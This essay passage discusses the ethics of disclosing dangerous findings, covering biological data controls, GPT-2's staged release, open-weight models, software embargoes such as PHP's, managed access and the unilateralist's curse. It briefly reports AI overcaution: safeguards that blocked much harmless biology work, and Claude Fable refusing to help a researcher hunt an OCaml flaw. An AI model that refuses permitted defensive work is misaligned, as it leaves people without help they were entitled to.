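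*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) cited more than 100 researchers who had endorsed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of such models. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives the detailed proposal, which sorts biological data into five levels according to how much they would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities. The lowest level covers the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data on virus variants that experiments have shown to spread better, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than known natural ones. The flu laboratories' results would probably have belonged at that level.

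At the upper levels, researchers would run their programs on the data inside a secure system and take away only checked results. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Scientists would get decisions within a guaranteed time and could appeal. The restrictions would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, since sharing data quickly matters most then.

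Early evidence suggests this would work. Both ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral data out of the training. Some of the researchers who made the proposal also compared versions of Evo 2 trained with and without data on human viruses. The version trained with the data was better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. Vaccine makers want those predictions too, so the restrictions would also hinder defenders.

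The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argued that restricting "large swaths" of data would probably hinder research and be impractical, since models depend on the data. The 2026 proposal is much narrower, but its first restricted level still includes genetic sequences from viruses that infect any animal or plant. The controls at that level are light, mainly registered access and a record of use, but a large number of laboratories would have to follow them.

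Bloomfield and colleagues also admit that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone. If these models keep improving, restricting experimental results will achieve less than they hope. Their proposal applies only to new data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can take back data already on the open web. Its benefit therefore depends on future experiments being more useful for training than the data already online.

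### GPT-2

Whether to publish a model itself first became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI called this staged release and argued that it gave people time to study the risks and watch for misuse at each step.

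Critics complained of hype and thought that withholding the model mainly hurt academic research. Two attempts to replicate the model soon tested the policy. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy and planned to release it, arguing that the public needed to learn how easily machines could fake text. He dropped the plan after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, because he had come to think a release would weaken a norm of caution that might matter more for later models. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released a replica made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could do the same and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text.

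Both sides argued on security grounds. OpenAI wanted a delay so that defenders could prepare, and Gokaslan and Cohen wanted a release for the same reason. The replica supports the first premise of the transparency argument, that others will soon have the knowledge anyway. But it took six months, and its makers had OpenAI's paper to work from. OpenAI had announced that the method worked and explained much of it, withholding only the finished tool.

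In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The full model also did little visible harm after its release, so the case can't show whether staged release prevents harm. But it suggests that a company can delay release by nine months without stopping research, and that withholding a model gives little protection when two graduates can reproduce it with borrowed computing power. Training a leading model now costs far more than students can raise, so fewer people can copy one independently.

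*Claude Mythos*, by Mowshowitz, notes that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in 2026, was the first model since GPT-2 not initially released for public use. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of a general worry about what a text generator might do, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit flaws in nearly all major software.

### Weights that nobody can recall

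Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Releasing them is more like publishing a working exploit than explaining a flaw. Such releases are also irreversible, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as having "no undo button".

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user overnight. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%, because the safeguards had been stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic could have tightened the safeguards just as easily. Such a company can also see some of what its users are doing. A month later, Anthropic reported that it had blocked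 misuse that could have supported biological weapons (Associated Press, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or block a copy running on someone else's machine.

The third premise, that a fix reaches the people exposed, fails when the flaw is that a model helps with weapons. With ordinary software, the owner of an unpatched program is usually the victim of the flaw and has every reason to install the patch. Here, the attacker would have to install it. Publishing the flaw can help the developer improve its next model, but the attacker will keep the old one. The premise holds much better for flaws that hurt the model's own users, such as a tendency to write insecure code, because those users will want the new version.

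*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four benefits of open weights: outsiders can check a model's properties, safety groups and academics can study it, more people can use and adapt it, and power over AI is spread more widely. The first two are security benefits. For example, O'Brien and colleagues released both their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone can check, without a company's permission, whether the filtering works. The other two benefits may also justify a release, but they don't make anyone safer from a weapon.

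Open models also give defenders access that no company can refuse. After Claude Fable refused to help Anil Madhavapeddy look for the OCaml flaw, a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, did the work. Users can run open models on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank doesn't have to send its data to anyone. But attackers get the same access, and the NCSC found many of them using cheap open models this autumn. A defender who fails a company's checks can at least apply again.

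How much danger a new open model adds depends on what people can already download. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. But open models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI did about as well, so an attacker gained little from one more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as still unclear.

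But this reasoning can justify every release in turn. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the best one already available, no developer takes a large step, yet after ten releases attackers may have a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start. Shevlane and Dafoe saw the same problem in laboratories that publish because a rival is about to. A developer could avoid it by comparing a new model with a fixed level of danger instead of with existing models.

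The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes close to this. It concludes that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The November framework cites that conclusion but omits the capability condition, which matters most for the models it covers, the most capable open ones.

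The lack of any widespread catastrophic misuse so far is surely some evidence about the safety of the models already released, although *Beyond the Binary* cautions that it is not evidence of safety. It fits Hong and colleagues' finding that the models of 2025 gave novices little help. It is much weaker evidence about an open-weight version of a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

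Openness also doesn't reliably push developers to prepare for such a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that private developers currently have limited incentives to build strong safeguards for open models. As with software vendors, the incentives are weak because the harm from misuse falls mostly on people who are not the developer's customers. They may be even weaker for open models, because a developer that gives a model away has hardly any sales of it to lose.

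The best remaining argument for release is that defenders have time to prepare. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, which gives defenders a chance to see what a new capability can do before everyone has it. In software, that is about two to four times Project Zero's 90-day deadline, and long enough to fix many flaws if maintainers can keep up. In biology, it is about as long as the first Covid-19 vaccine took to develop, but far shorter than the wait for a smallpox drug after the mousepox paper.

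## Can the benefits be had without full publication?

Defenders get those six to twelve months only because the developers of open models happen to be behind. Someone with a dangerous result can also give defenders time on purpose by telling them first. The fourth premise of the transparency argument is that nothing short of publication works as well. If a narrower release helps defenders nearly as much as publication and helps attackers much less, the premise is false and the argument supports the narrower release.

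Full publication gives everyone all the details at once. Someone who discovers dangerous information can instead limit who receives it, how much they receive and when, and can relax those limits over time. For example, the discoverer of a software flaw might give the vendor full details immediately, warn the vendor's customers a week later, and publish the rest once most people have the patch.

### An alert without details

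Google's Project Zero still gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, but since 29 July 2025 it has also publicly announced each report within about a week of making it. The announcement gives only the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days end.

Project Zero wants these notices to shorten a delay that begins after a vendor writes a patch. Phone makers use chips and drivers from several other companies. When a chip designer fixes a driver, the phone maker has to include the fix in its own update, and then the owner has to install it. Tim Willis, who announced the trial, calls the wait between the chip designer's fix and the phone maker's update the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that knows its supplier has an open report can ask about it and plan an update. Without the notice, it may not realize that a routine-looking driver update is urgent.

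Some vendors send updates straight to users, so there is no phone maker to warn. Willis concedes that the notice may bring these vendors only unwelcome attention. But they account for a minority of the team's reports, and he prefers one rule for everyone.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but thought a notice that doesn't say how severe the flaw is could easily cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, since it benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors' products. The team does list Google's own failures, including three flaws in BigWave, the video hardware in Google's phones, that took 199 to 201 days to fix, more than twice the deadline. But Google still chooses which products the team examines.

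It is hard to tell whether the notices have narrowed the gap, because Google Project Zero's table of flaws reported in 2025 records a measured gap in only one case. By mid-March 2026, the table listed 38 closed reports. For 19 of them, the date on which the first user's device received the fix is "Unknown". Nearly all the other reports give the date of the fix itself, mostly for Windows, which Microsoft updates directly. The one measured gap is for a flaw in Samsung's image software. Samsung fixed it on 7 October 2025, and the first phone known to have the fix received it three weeks later.

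### Seventy-one days for PHP

An embargo tells a few people everything. PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites, recently put one to a severe test.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that one of its contractors saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024, when nobody could show how to attack it. The security team had several possible fixes, all with drawbacks, and needed consensus to choose one. Few people understood that part of the code, so work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server without logging in. The repair became the foundation's top priority, and the project released patches for this and a related flaw on 21 October, 71 days later.

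This fits Schneier's observation that vendors put off fixing a theoretical flaw until someone demonstrates it. But Calif's private demonstration was enough to make the foundation act. Publishing it in August would have shown attackers how to break into a large part of the web while site owners had no patch. Publication could hardly have made the foundation hurry more, since its staff ended up working weekends and around the clock.

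The embargo broke down just before the end. In *PHP2Shell*, Katie Moussouris (2026) describes how the flaws' official ID numbers leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release. PHP announced that patches were coming and moved their release a day earlier. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of its demonstration. The next morning Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the patch under embargo, shipped it to its users more than six hours before everyone else was due to get it.

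At least one attacker may not have needed the leak. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on release day. Even so, Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the web had largely escaped a wave of mass hacks.

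If the attempt Amazon recorded was the first, attackers knew of the flaw for about 4 of the 71 days. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed. But even if publication had halved the repair time, it would have left sites exposed for more days than the embargo did, unless attackers had already found the flaw by mid-September.

### OpenAI's five stages

Calif had found its PHP flaw with an OpenAI model, as part of an OpenAI programme for open-source security. On the day of the patches, OpenAI proposed a general procedure for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

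1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to check whether the fix is complete.
2. Organizations that need time to prepare get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older version, and a security company might write filters that block attacks.
3. Governments join in. For PHP, these included the White House and CISA.
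4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping people install it.

Maintainers have the final say on who learns of a flaw early. They consider what an organization protects, how long it needs and whether it can handle sensitive information, and they give each participant only the information its job requires. A company watching for intruders may need to know only what traces an attack leaves in its logs, while another may need the working exploit. The group revisits the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, a public patch reveals it or the repair stalls.

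OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Cloudflare and Wiz, among others, with helping to prepare protections before the PHP disclosure. A firm such as Cloudflare can filter attacks on many websites at once, including those of small businesses that nobody would think to contact.

The criteria leave maintainers with a trade-off between protecting more sites and risking a leak. Suppose attacks just after the release would do 100 units of harm if nobody had prepared, and an early leak would add another 200. If telling one more company raises the chance of a leak by 1 percentage point, it adds 2 units of expected harm. Telling a host that can protect 10% of the vulnerable sites prevents 10 units, so it is clearly worthwhile, but telling a host with 1% prevents only one unit, less than the harm it adds. Applying this reasoning to every candidate produces a list made up almost entirely of large companies.

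### The quarrel over embargoes

Small companies therefore have a reasonable complaint. A rule against favouring anyone exists, but under it no one gets advance notice. In a message quoted on Hacker News (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman explained that the Linux kernel's security team can't notify anyone early, because it would then have to tell everyone about everything. Another commenter said that the team is reasonable when a maintainer asks to warn distributors about a particular flaw. Without such a warning, a distributor that packages Linux for millions of people may have to start work at the same time as the attackers.

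Embargoes also leak, and they leak more often as more people find the same flaw. Wiz independently reported the PHP flaws 13 days after Calif's first report. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that after a researcher mentioned a PHP bug was coming, his team used an AI model to find the same bugs that night. Anil Madhavapeddy ran into the same problem with rumours in OCaml. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that he concluded projects need to patch and release faster.

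The Linux kernel developers have gone further, and their documentation now tells anyone who found a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* explains that this is because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time. For PHP, that rule would have meant treating the flaw as public more than two months before there was a patch.

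Leaks do less damage if they come late. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky coordinated the repair of a flaw in DNS and begged other researchers not to speculate about it in public. A security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. By then secrecy had provided most of its benefit, because vendors had had time to finish the patches and users had had time to install them.

Embargoes also make work harder for the people fixing the flaws. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, explains that maintainers working under an embargo can't use their public code repository or its automated tests, or ask the community to review or test the fix. They also have to remember who knows what about each flaw. He thinks most leaks happen because someone forgets a step, which is an easy mistake for volunteers who do this many times a month. Bressers supports curl's decision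 to handle its less serious flaws in public, though he calls his predictions speculation and accepts that leaving a critical flaw in a public tracker for months might help attackers.

Secrecy can also give users a false sense of security, as Jeff Kaufman argued about Dirty Frag. PHP's users had no warning for more than two months, and then hundreds of sites went offline in a day. Earlier notice would have given the sites' owners time to plan. But Lorenc's story suggests that even a notice that only named PHP would have been risky. A Project Zero-style alert is safer for a phone with thousands of components than for a project where a skilled team can find the flaw overnight.

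Red Hat, the Linux company, defends coordinated disclosure mainly on the grounds that the embargo is short. It describes an embargo as a head start for defenders, typically of under 30 days, that ends when everyone publishes the fix and the details together. If the flaw leaks early, Red Hat discloses it immediately so that customers know about the risk. On the company's blog, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI can't replace a process based on human trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish, noting that experts still have to confirm each finding, judge its real impact and write a reliable fix.

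Trust breaks down when one member can gain by publishing first. In November 2026 a company published details of a serious flaw about six hours before the vendor released its patch. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, blamed the race for headlines. He works for Semgrep, a security company that had advance notice and had prepared protections for its own customers, so he was defending a system that benefits his employer. He still has a good case, because most users had no patch to install when the details came out.

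An early patch from one supplier is harder to judge. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* reports that OpenBSD's developers published their fix for the KRACK flaws before other vendors, while researchers were still coordinating the repair. This made OpenBSD's users safer, but it also let anyone study the fix to work out how to attack users of other systems. Chainguard's early release had the same drawback. Both cases are reasons for suppliers to release their patches together.

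A short embargo also works only if the flaw can be fixed quickly. Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, accepted that the Linux distributions' 14-day limit might not always be enough, especially for processor flaws that affect several operating systems. For PHP, a 14-day embargo would have ended on 25 August and a 30-day one on 10 September, both well before the fix was ready. A better rule might allow a long embargo while people are making real progress on a fix, and a very short one after they finish it.

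### Redesigned proteins

The best example of coordinated disclosure in biology concerns the programs that DNA companies use to screen orders. In 2023 a team led by Microsoft researchers began testing whether these programs would still recognize dangerous proteins that AI design tools had altered. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the work, known as the Paraphrase Project, in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

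The researchers generated more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening programs. The programs recognized the natural proteins well but could not reliably detect the altered ones, and some did much worse than others. The team privately alerted the programs' makers, who helped develop and distribute patches before the paper came out.

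After the repairs, the programs caught an average of 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work like the natural protein, and a smaller share of those that seemed less likely to work. Those likelihoods are only computer predictions, since nobody made any of the proteins. The repairs also don't help if a company doesn't screen its orders.

The published paper warned other scientists about the weakness and explained how the team had responded. The sensitive data and methods are under managed access, which means only vetted people can get them, on stated conditions. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, decides who qualifies. It checks applicants' identity, affiliation and purpose, sorts the material by hazard level, and requires approved users to sign an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy. The arrangement allows for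 wider release if the material becomes less sensitive, and for another organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft funded an endowment to pay for it.

The American biosecurity board lacked this kind of system for the flu papers. Having an outside body decide also avoids the suspicion of self-interest that arose over botulinum toxin H. An honest scientist without a well-known institution may still find it hard to get access, and IBBIS can't recall a file from an approved user who leaks it.

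The narrower release gave defenders nearly all the benefits of full publication. The makers of the screening programs got the details, and other researchers can apply for them. An expert attacker could perhaps repeat some of the work, since the AI tools were openly available, but less capable attackers didn't get a finished set of results.

Managed access is unlikely to work as well for a dangerous virus as it did for software, where a few developers could repair the vulnerable programs and distribute the fixes. If the weakness is in human immunity, managed access can get the details to vaccine researchers, but they may need years to produce a vaccine.

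### A head start with Mythos Preview

Anthropic did something similar with a whole AI model. In April 2026 it announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but it gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to around forty other organizations that build or maintain important software. They could look for flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable tool.

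Large companies such as Oracle used the time well, but most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects still had no known patch by November. A head start in finding flaws protects users only if somebody has enough time to fix them.

Critics of such a release can say that it left most of the world's companies, hospitals and government offices exposed, because they were not on the list and could not run the model to find their own flaws. For most of them, though, the alternative to compare it with is a public release in April, which would have given attackers the model on the same day. A hospital with two IT staff would almost certainly have been too slow to fix its flaws before attackers used them. It gained more from having Microsoft and Apple fix the software it uses.

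The complaint is much stronger from those who could have used the model well, such as a mid-sized software company or a bank with its own security team. Others could also help them. For example, PHP was scanned with Mythos through Alpha-Omega, a group that supports open-source security, although the danger from PHP's old problem became clear only with Calif's report in August.

That report also shows how short the head start was. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, about four months after Anthropic's announcement. That is longer than Project Zero's deadline, but it had to cover thousands of flaws at once. Anthropic could give its partners a head start only until someone else built a comparable model.

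### Where a middle course fails

All these arrangements depend on somebody who can act on the private information. Old versions of a program may no longer get security updates, and OpenAI is still asking for advice on how to fix these older versions. The developer of an abandoned program may not answer. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) relays Melissa Hathaway's call for governments and industry to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair, partly because of the risk from unsupported systems. *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI's June announcement of its open-source programme, offers maintainers help with writing patches as well as finding flaws.

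If nobody is available to write a fix, the right response depends on what users can do. The owner of an obsolete router can replace it, so a public warning is useful even without technical detail. When the weakness is in the human immune system, which nobody can replace, an embargo has no natural end, but publication would only make things worse.

A vendor may also refuse to fix a flaw that it could fix. Once the deadline passes, the finder has to publish something but can choose how much. Naming the product, the danger and any way of avoiding it lets customers protect themselves and pressures the vendor. If the vendor dismisses the danger as theoretical, demonstrating the flaw to a trusted outsider, such as CERT/CC, may settle the matter without giving everyone an exploit. PHP's delay after 2024 was different, because its team wanted to fix the problem but lacked people and couldn't agree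 on a solution. A deadline might have forced a decision, but the team would still have been short of people.

The case for keeping a flaw secret is weakest when attackers are already using it, because defenders are then the main people who don't know about it. Red Hat ends an embargo when the secret leaks, and Chainguard's policy is to coordinate unless there is evidence of attacks. But people can disagree about the evidence. Lorenc said he released the PHP fix early because exploits were in use. The PHP Foundation called this a unilateral breach and said its team had found no working public exploit. Both claims about exploits may have been right, because the attempt Amazon recorded could have come from someone with a private exploit. If the parties had agreed beforehand on what counted as an attack and who would announce it, every PHP user could have received a warning that morning, instead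 of only Chainguard's users receiving a patch.

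## Who may decide, and who answers for the harm

Dan Lorenc released the PHP fix more than six hours before the agreed time because he judged that waiting was more dangerous. Even if he was right and fewer people were harmed as a result, the PHP Foundation could still object that the decision wasn't his to make, since it exposed everyone who got PHP from somewhere other than Chainguard.

The transparency argument has a similar gap at its last step. If its four premises hold, publication lowers total harm. Whether that justifies publishing is a moral question that figures on patches and attacks alone can't settle.

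The philosopher Thomas Douglas, in a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, suggests starting with expected value, because everyone should agree that the possible outcomes, their likelihood and how good or bad they would be all matter. Anyone who wants to add other considerations should have to argue for them. Risk is one possible addition. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of a good use worth 100 and, independently, a 50% chance of a bad use worth −100. Publishing and staying silent both have an expected value of zero, but publishing carries a 25% chance that only the bad use happens. Someone who thinks we should be cautious with other people's lives will stay silent.

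### Blame for what others do

A publisher whose work helps an attacker can say that the attacker freely chose to attack. The chapter breaks this defence into three claims: that the publisher allowed the harm but didn't cause it, that the publisher foresaw it but didn't intend it, and that the publisher was at most an accomplice to somebody else's wrong.

Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, replies with a comparison to arms manufacturers, who don't fire their weapons and seldom intend anyone to misuse them. Most people still think these manufacturers should consider who is buying. The same goes for companies that sell household chemicals which criminals can turn into illegal drugs. Not intending the harm may weaken the duty to think about misuse, but doesn't remove it.

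The comparison with arms dealing is imperfect. An arms dealer can turn away a suspicious customer, while someone who posts an exploit makes it available to everyone at once. But the post also reaches the likely victims, who may be able to use it to protect themselves, whereas selling weapons to an enemy rarely helps the people they are used against.

How much blame a publisher deserves probably depends on how foreseeable the misuse was, how much the publication added to it, and whether a safer option would have served the same purpose. The last factor counts heavily against the researcher behind Exploitarium, who had used coordinated disclosure before. Blaming the publisher doesn't excuse the attacker, or a vendor who ignored a private report for three months. Someone who finds a flaw and tells nobody may also share the blame if attackers find it too.

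Some philosophers use the doctrine of double effect to decide when someone may cause a harm that they foresee but don't intend. Suzanne Uniacke sets out its traditional conditions in the same collection. The act itself must be good or neutral, and the person must not intend the bad effect. The good effect must not come about by means of the bad one, and must be good enough to compensate for it. Uniacke doesn't consider dual-use research a typical case of double effect, but thinks some of the same considerations apply.

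Full disclosure may not meet the condition about means. If administrators read about a flaw and switch off the affected service, the benefit comes directly from the information. But if the vendor acts only because attackers are now hurting its customers, the customers' losses are the means of getting the patch. A publisher could answer that embarrassment alone is enough to make the vendor act, without any attack. This is sometimes true, and it is another reason to favour deadlines, since a vendor that meets one has acted under pressure without any customer getting hurt. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would reject the condition altogether.

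Scientists have also claimed that the uses of their work are not their concern. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead" and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Douglas considers the division of moral labour a better defence. A lawyer argues for one client and leaves it to the legal system to produce fair verdicts. In the same way, scientists could pursue knowledge and leave it to expert agencies to assess how people might misuse it. The agencies would know more about security and could assess a whole type of research at once.

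Scientists and journals can claim to have delegated the assessment of publication risks to agencies only if the agencies actually carry it out. Douglas points out that research ethics committees generally look at how scientists carry out a study, not at what others might do with the results. Even the American policy of July 2026 leaves most decisions about publication to scientists and journals.

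Miller, in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, treats the problem as one of collective responsibility, as do some bioethicists. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that no single person controls knowledge once it moves between fields and countries, and that asking who could notice a risk and act on it is more useful than asking what the researcher intended. When responsibility is shared this widely, everyone may assume somebody else is dealing with the risk. Asking who can act helps with that, because at the moment of publication those people are usually the author and the editor.

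### The people nobody asked

People exposed to a published flaw or pathogen rarely agreed to the risk, and the risk isn't spread evenly. Suppose 1,000 organizations use a flawed program, and each has a 10% chance of a break-in if the flaw stays secret, for a total of 100 expected break-ins. Publication prompts 900 of them to patch quickly, which cuts their risk to 5%. The other 100 have no IT staff, and their risk rises to 40%. Publication lowers the expected total from 100 break-ins to 85, but it quadruples the risk for the organizations least able to cope.

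The best reply is that nobody agreed to secrecy either. Keeping the flaw quiet would leave 900 organizations at twice the risk, without their knowledge, for the benefit of the other 100. Since neither option has everyone's consent, the lack of consent can't rule out publication. It is still a reason to prefer options that leave nobody much worse off, such as waiting to publish until hosting companies have filters that protect small customers automatically. It also suggests that publishers who expect a particular group to suffer owe that group some help.

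A decision to publish in one country can endanger people in others. In 2005 scientists published work on the revived 1918 flu virus, including its genetic sequence. Gorman writes in *Biosecurity and Secrecy Policy* (2006) that American officials found the risk acceptable partly because Americans had some immunity, a comprehensive public health system and stockpiles of vaccine. Gorman objected that this ignored countries with less immunity, weak health systems and no stockpiles. Those countries also have little say in what scientists publish. Gorman cites a count in which 31 countries accounted for 98% of the world's highly cited papers.

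If officials justify publication by pointing to a vaccine, they should take into account the people who won't get it. Flu research can help poor countries too, though, and some of them supply the virus samples it depends on.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Authors often add that holding back would change nothing, because another group is about to publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to set this excuse aside in favour of a rule for the whole field.

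The excuse that others will publish anyway can be self-fulfilling. Five laboratories might have the same dangerous result, each willing to stay silent if the others do. If each expects the others to publish, all five will publish. Their predictions will be correct, but the result will be public only because all five acted on them.

A laboratory could reply that a rule protects nobody unless others follow it, and that its own restraint may only give a rival the credit. Douglas offers three answers. First, voluntary restraint has sometimes worked. In January 2012 the avian flu researchers agreed to stop certain experiments for 60 days. Any of them could have broken the agreement, but it lasted a year, which could be long enough to write new rules or prepare a defence. Second, small delays can add up, since later discoveries build on earlier ones. Third, people may have a reason not to join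 in collective wrongdoing even if their own share makes no difference, as many believe about their carbon emissions.

The third answer is the least useful because it rests on the assumption that publishing is wrong, which is usually the point in dispute. The first is the most useful, but the flu researchers were a small group who knew each other. Thousands of people hunting for software flaws would find it much harder to make such an agreement, let alone keep it.

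A field-wide rule can still account for rivals who may publish the same result. It might require researchers to withhold a dangerous result unless somebody else is certain to release it within days, and in that case to give defenders everything they need before publishing. The possibility that somebody will release it eventually would not be enough to justify publishing.

### What nobody can take back

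Because nobody can recall a publication, waiting can be worth something even when publishing looks like a good bet.

Suppose a result has an 80% chance of being safe to publish, with a benefit of 10, and a 20% chance of being dangerous, with a harm of 30. Publishing now has an expected value of 8 − 6, or 2, which is better than never publishing. Now suppose that a year's delay would reduce the benefit to 8 but reveal whether the result is dangerous. The authors could then publish only if it was safe, and the expected value would be 80% of 8, or 6.4, more than three times that of publishing now.

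The delay is only worthwhile, though, if people learn something during it. If they know no more after a year and publish anyway, the expected value drops to 0.4. An author who wants to wait should be able to say what they are waiting to find out.

Some dangers also appear only after publication. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the risks of both sharing and secrecy, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give the example of the smallpox genome. It wasn't particularly dangerous when scientists published it, because nobody could yet build a virus from its sequence, but technology has since made it much more worrying.

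Staying silent can also cause irreversible harm. If nobody warns that a programming language encourages insecure code, companies may write so much software in it that replacing it becomes impractical. A patient whose medical records were stolen during an embargo can't get their privacy back. People who keep a secret also can't be sure they will control when it comes out, as Hyunwoo Kim discovered with Dirty Frag.

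Ethicists disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) begin with a presumption in favour of research, because knowledge and free inquiry are valuable in themselves. The German Ethics Council preferred the precautionary principle, which *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* interprets as requiring scientists to show that they are acting responsibly. A sensible compromise is to let the burden depend on the worst plausible outcome, so that publishing a way to make a virus spread needs far more justification than publishing a flaw in a photo editor.

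### Ten careful groups

Suppose ten groups have the same result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All of them want to do the right thing, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. Once one has published, the other nine can't prevent the harm by holding back.

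Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value the most. It can happen even when nobody is greedy or reckless, though competition for credit would make it worse.

The 65% figure assumes that each of the ten groups can publish without the others' permission, acts on its own opinion, and makes mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same expert, they are right or wrong together, and the chance of publication falls back to 10%. With two independent groups instead of ten, the chance is 19%. If publication would do good, having more groups helps, because only one has to decide to publish.

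A few people who disagree with a decision can defeat it by acting on their own, and this problem isn't limited to scientists. In 1997 a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused permission to use it for pest control. Crawford and colleagues report that the authorities believed farmers had smuggled it in and released it.

A group that knows about the curse can partly correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it imagine being the most optimistic group, with all the others against publishing, and ask whether it would still publish. They also calculate how much more cautious it should be in a simple model where the true values of projects and the errors in judging them both follow a standard bell curve. A single group should act if it estimates any benefit. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and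 with four, above 1.

The groups could also talk to each other, but sharing the details may be dangerous, and they may not know who else has the result. If they can find each other, they could vote. Publication would then win a majority only if at least six of the ten made the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed by consensus to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had discussed the safety problems together.

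Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision, since two out of three scientists might favour something that millions of people oppose. They also note that limiting the vote to people able to carry out the project could bias the result, because those who thought it was a bad idea may never have learned how to do it.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite danger. If ten reviewers must all approve a useful and harmless paper, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that someone blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the same curse in reverse and compare it to the vetoes in the UN Security Council. PHP's security team lost months because it needed a consensus before it could choose a fix. An arrangement is likely to go wrong if it lets any one person either publish or block publication.

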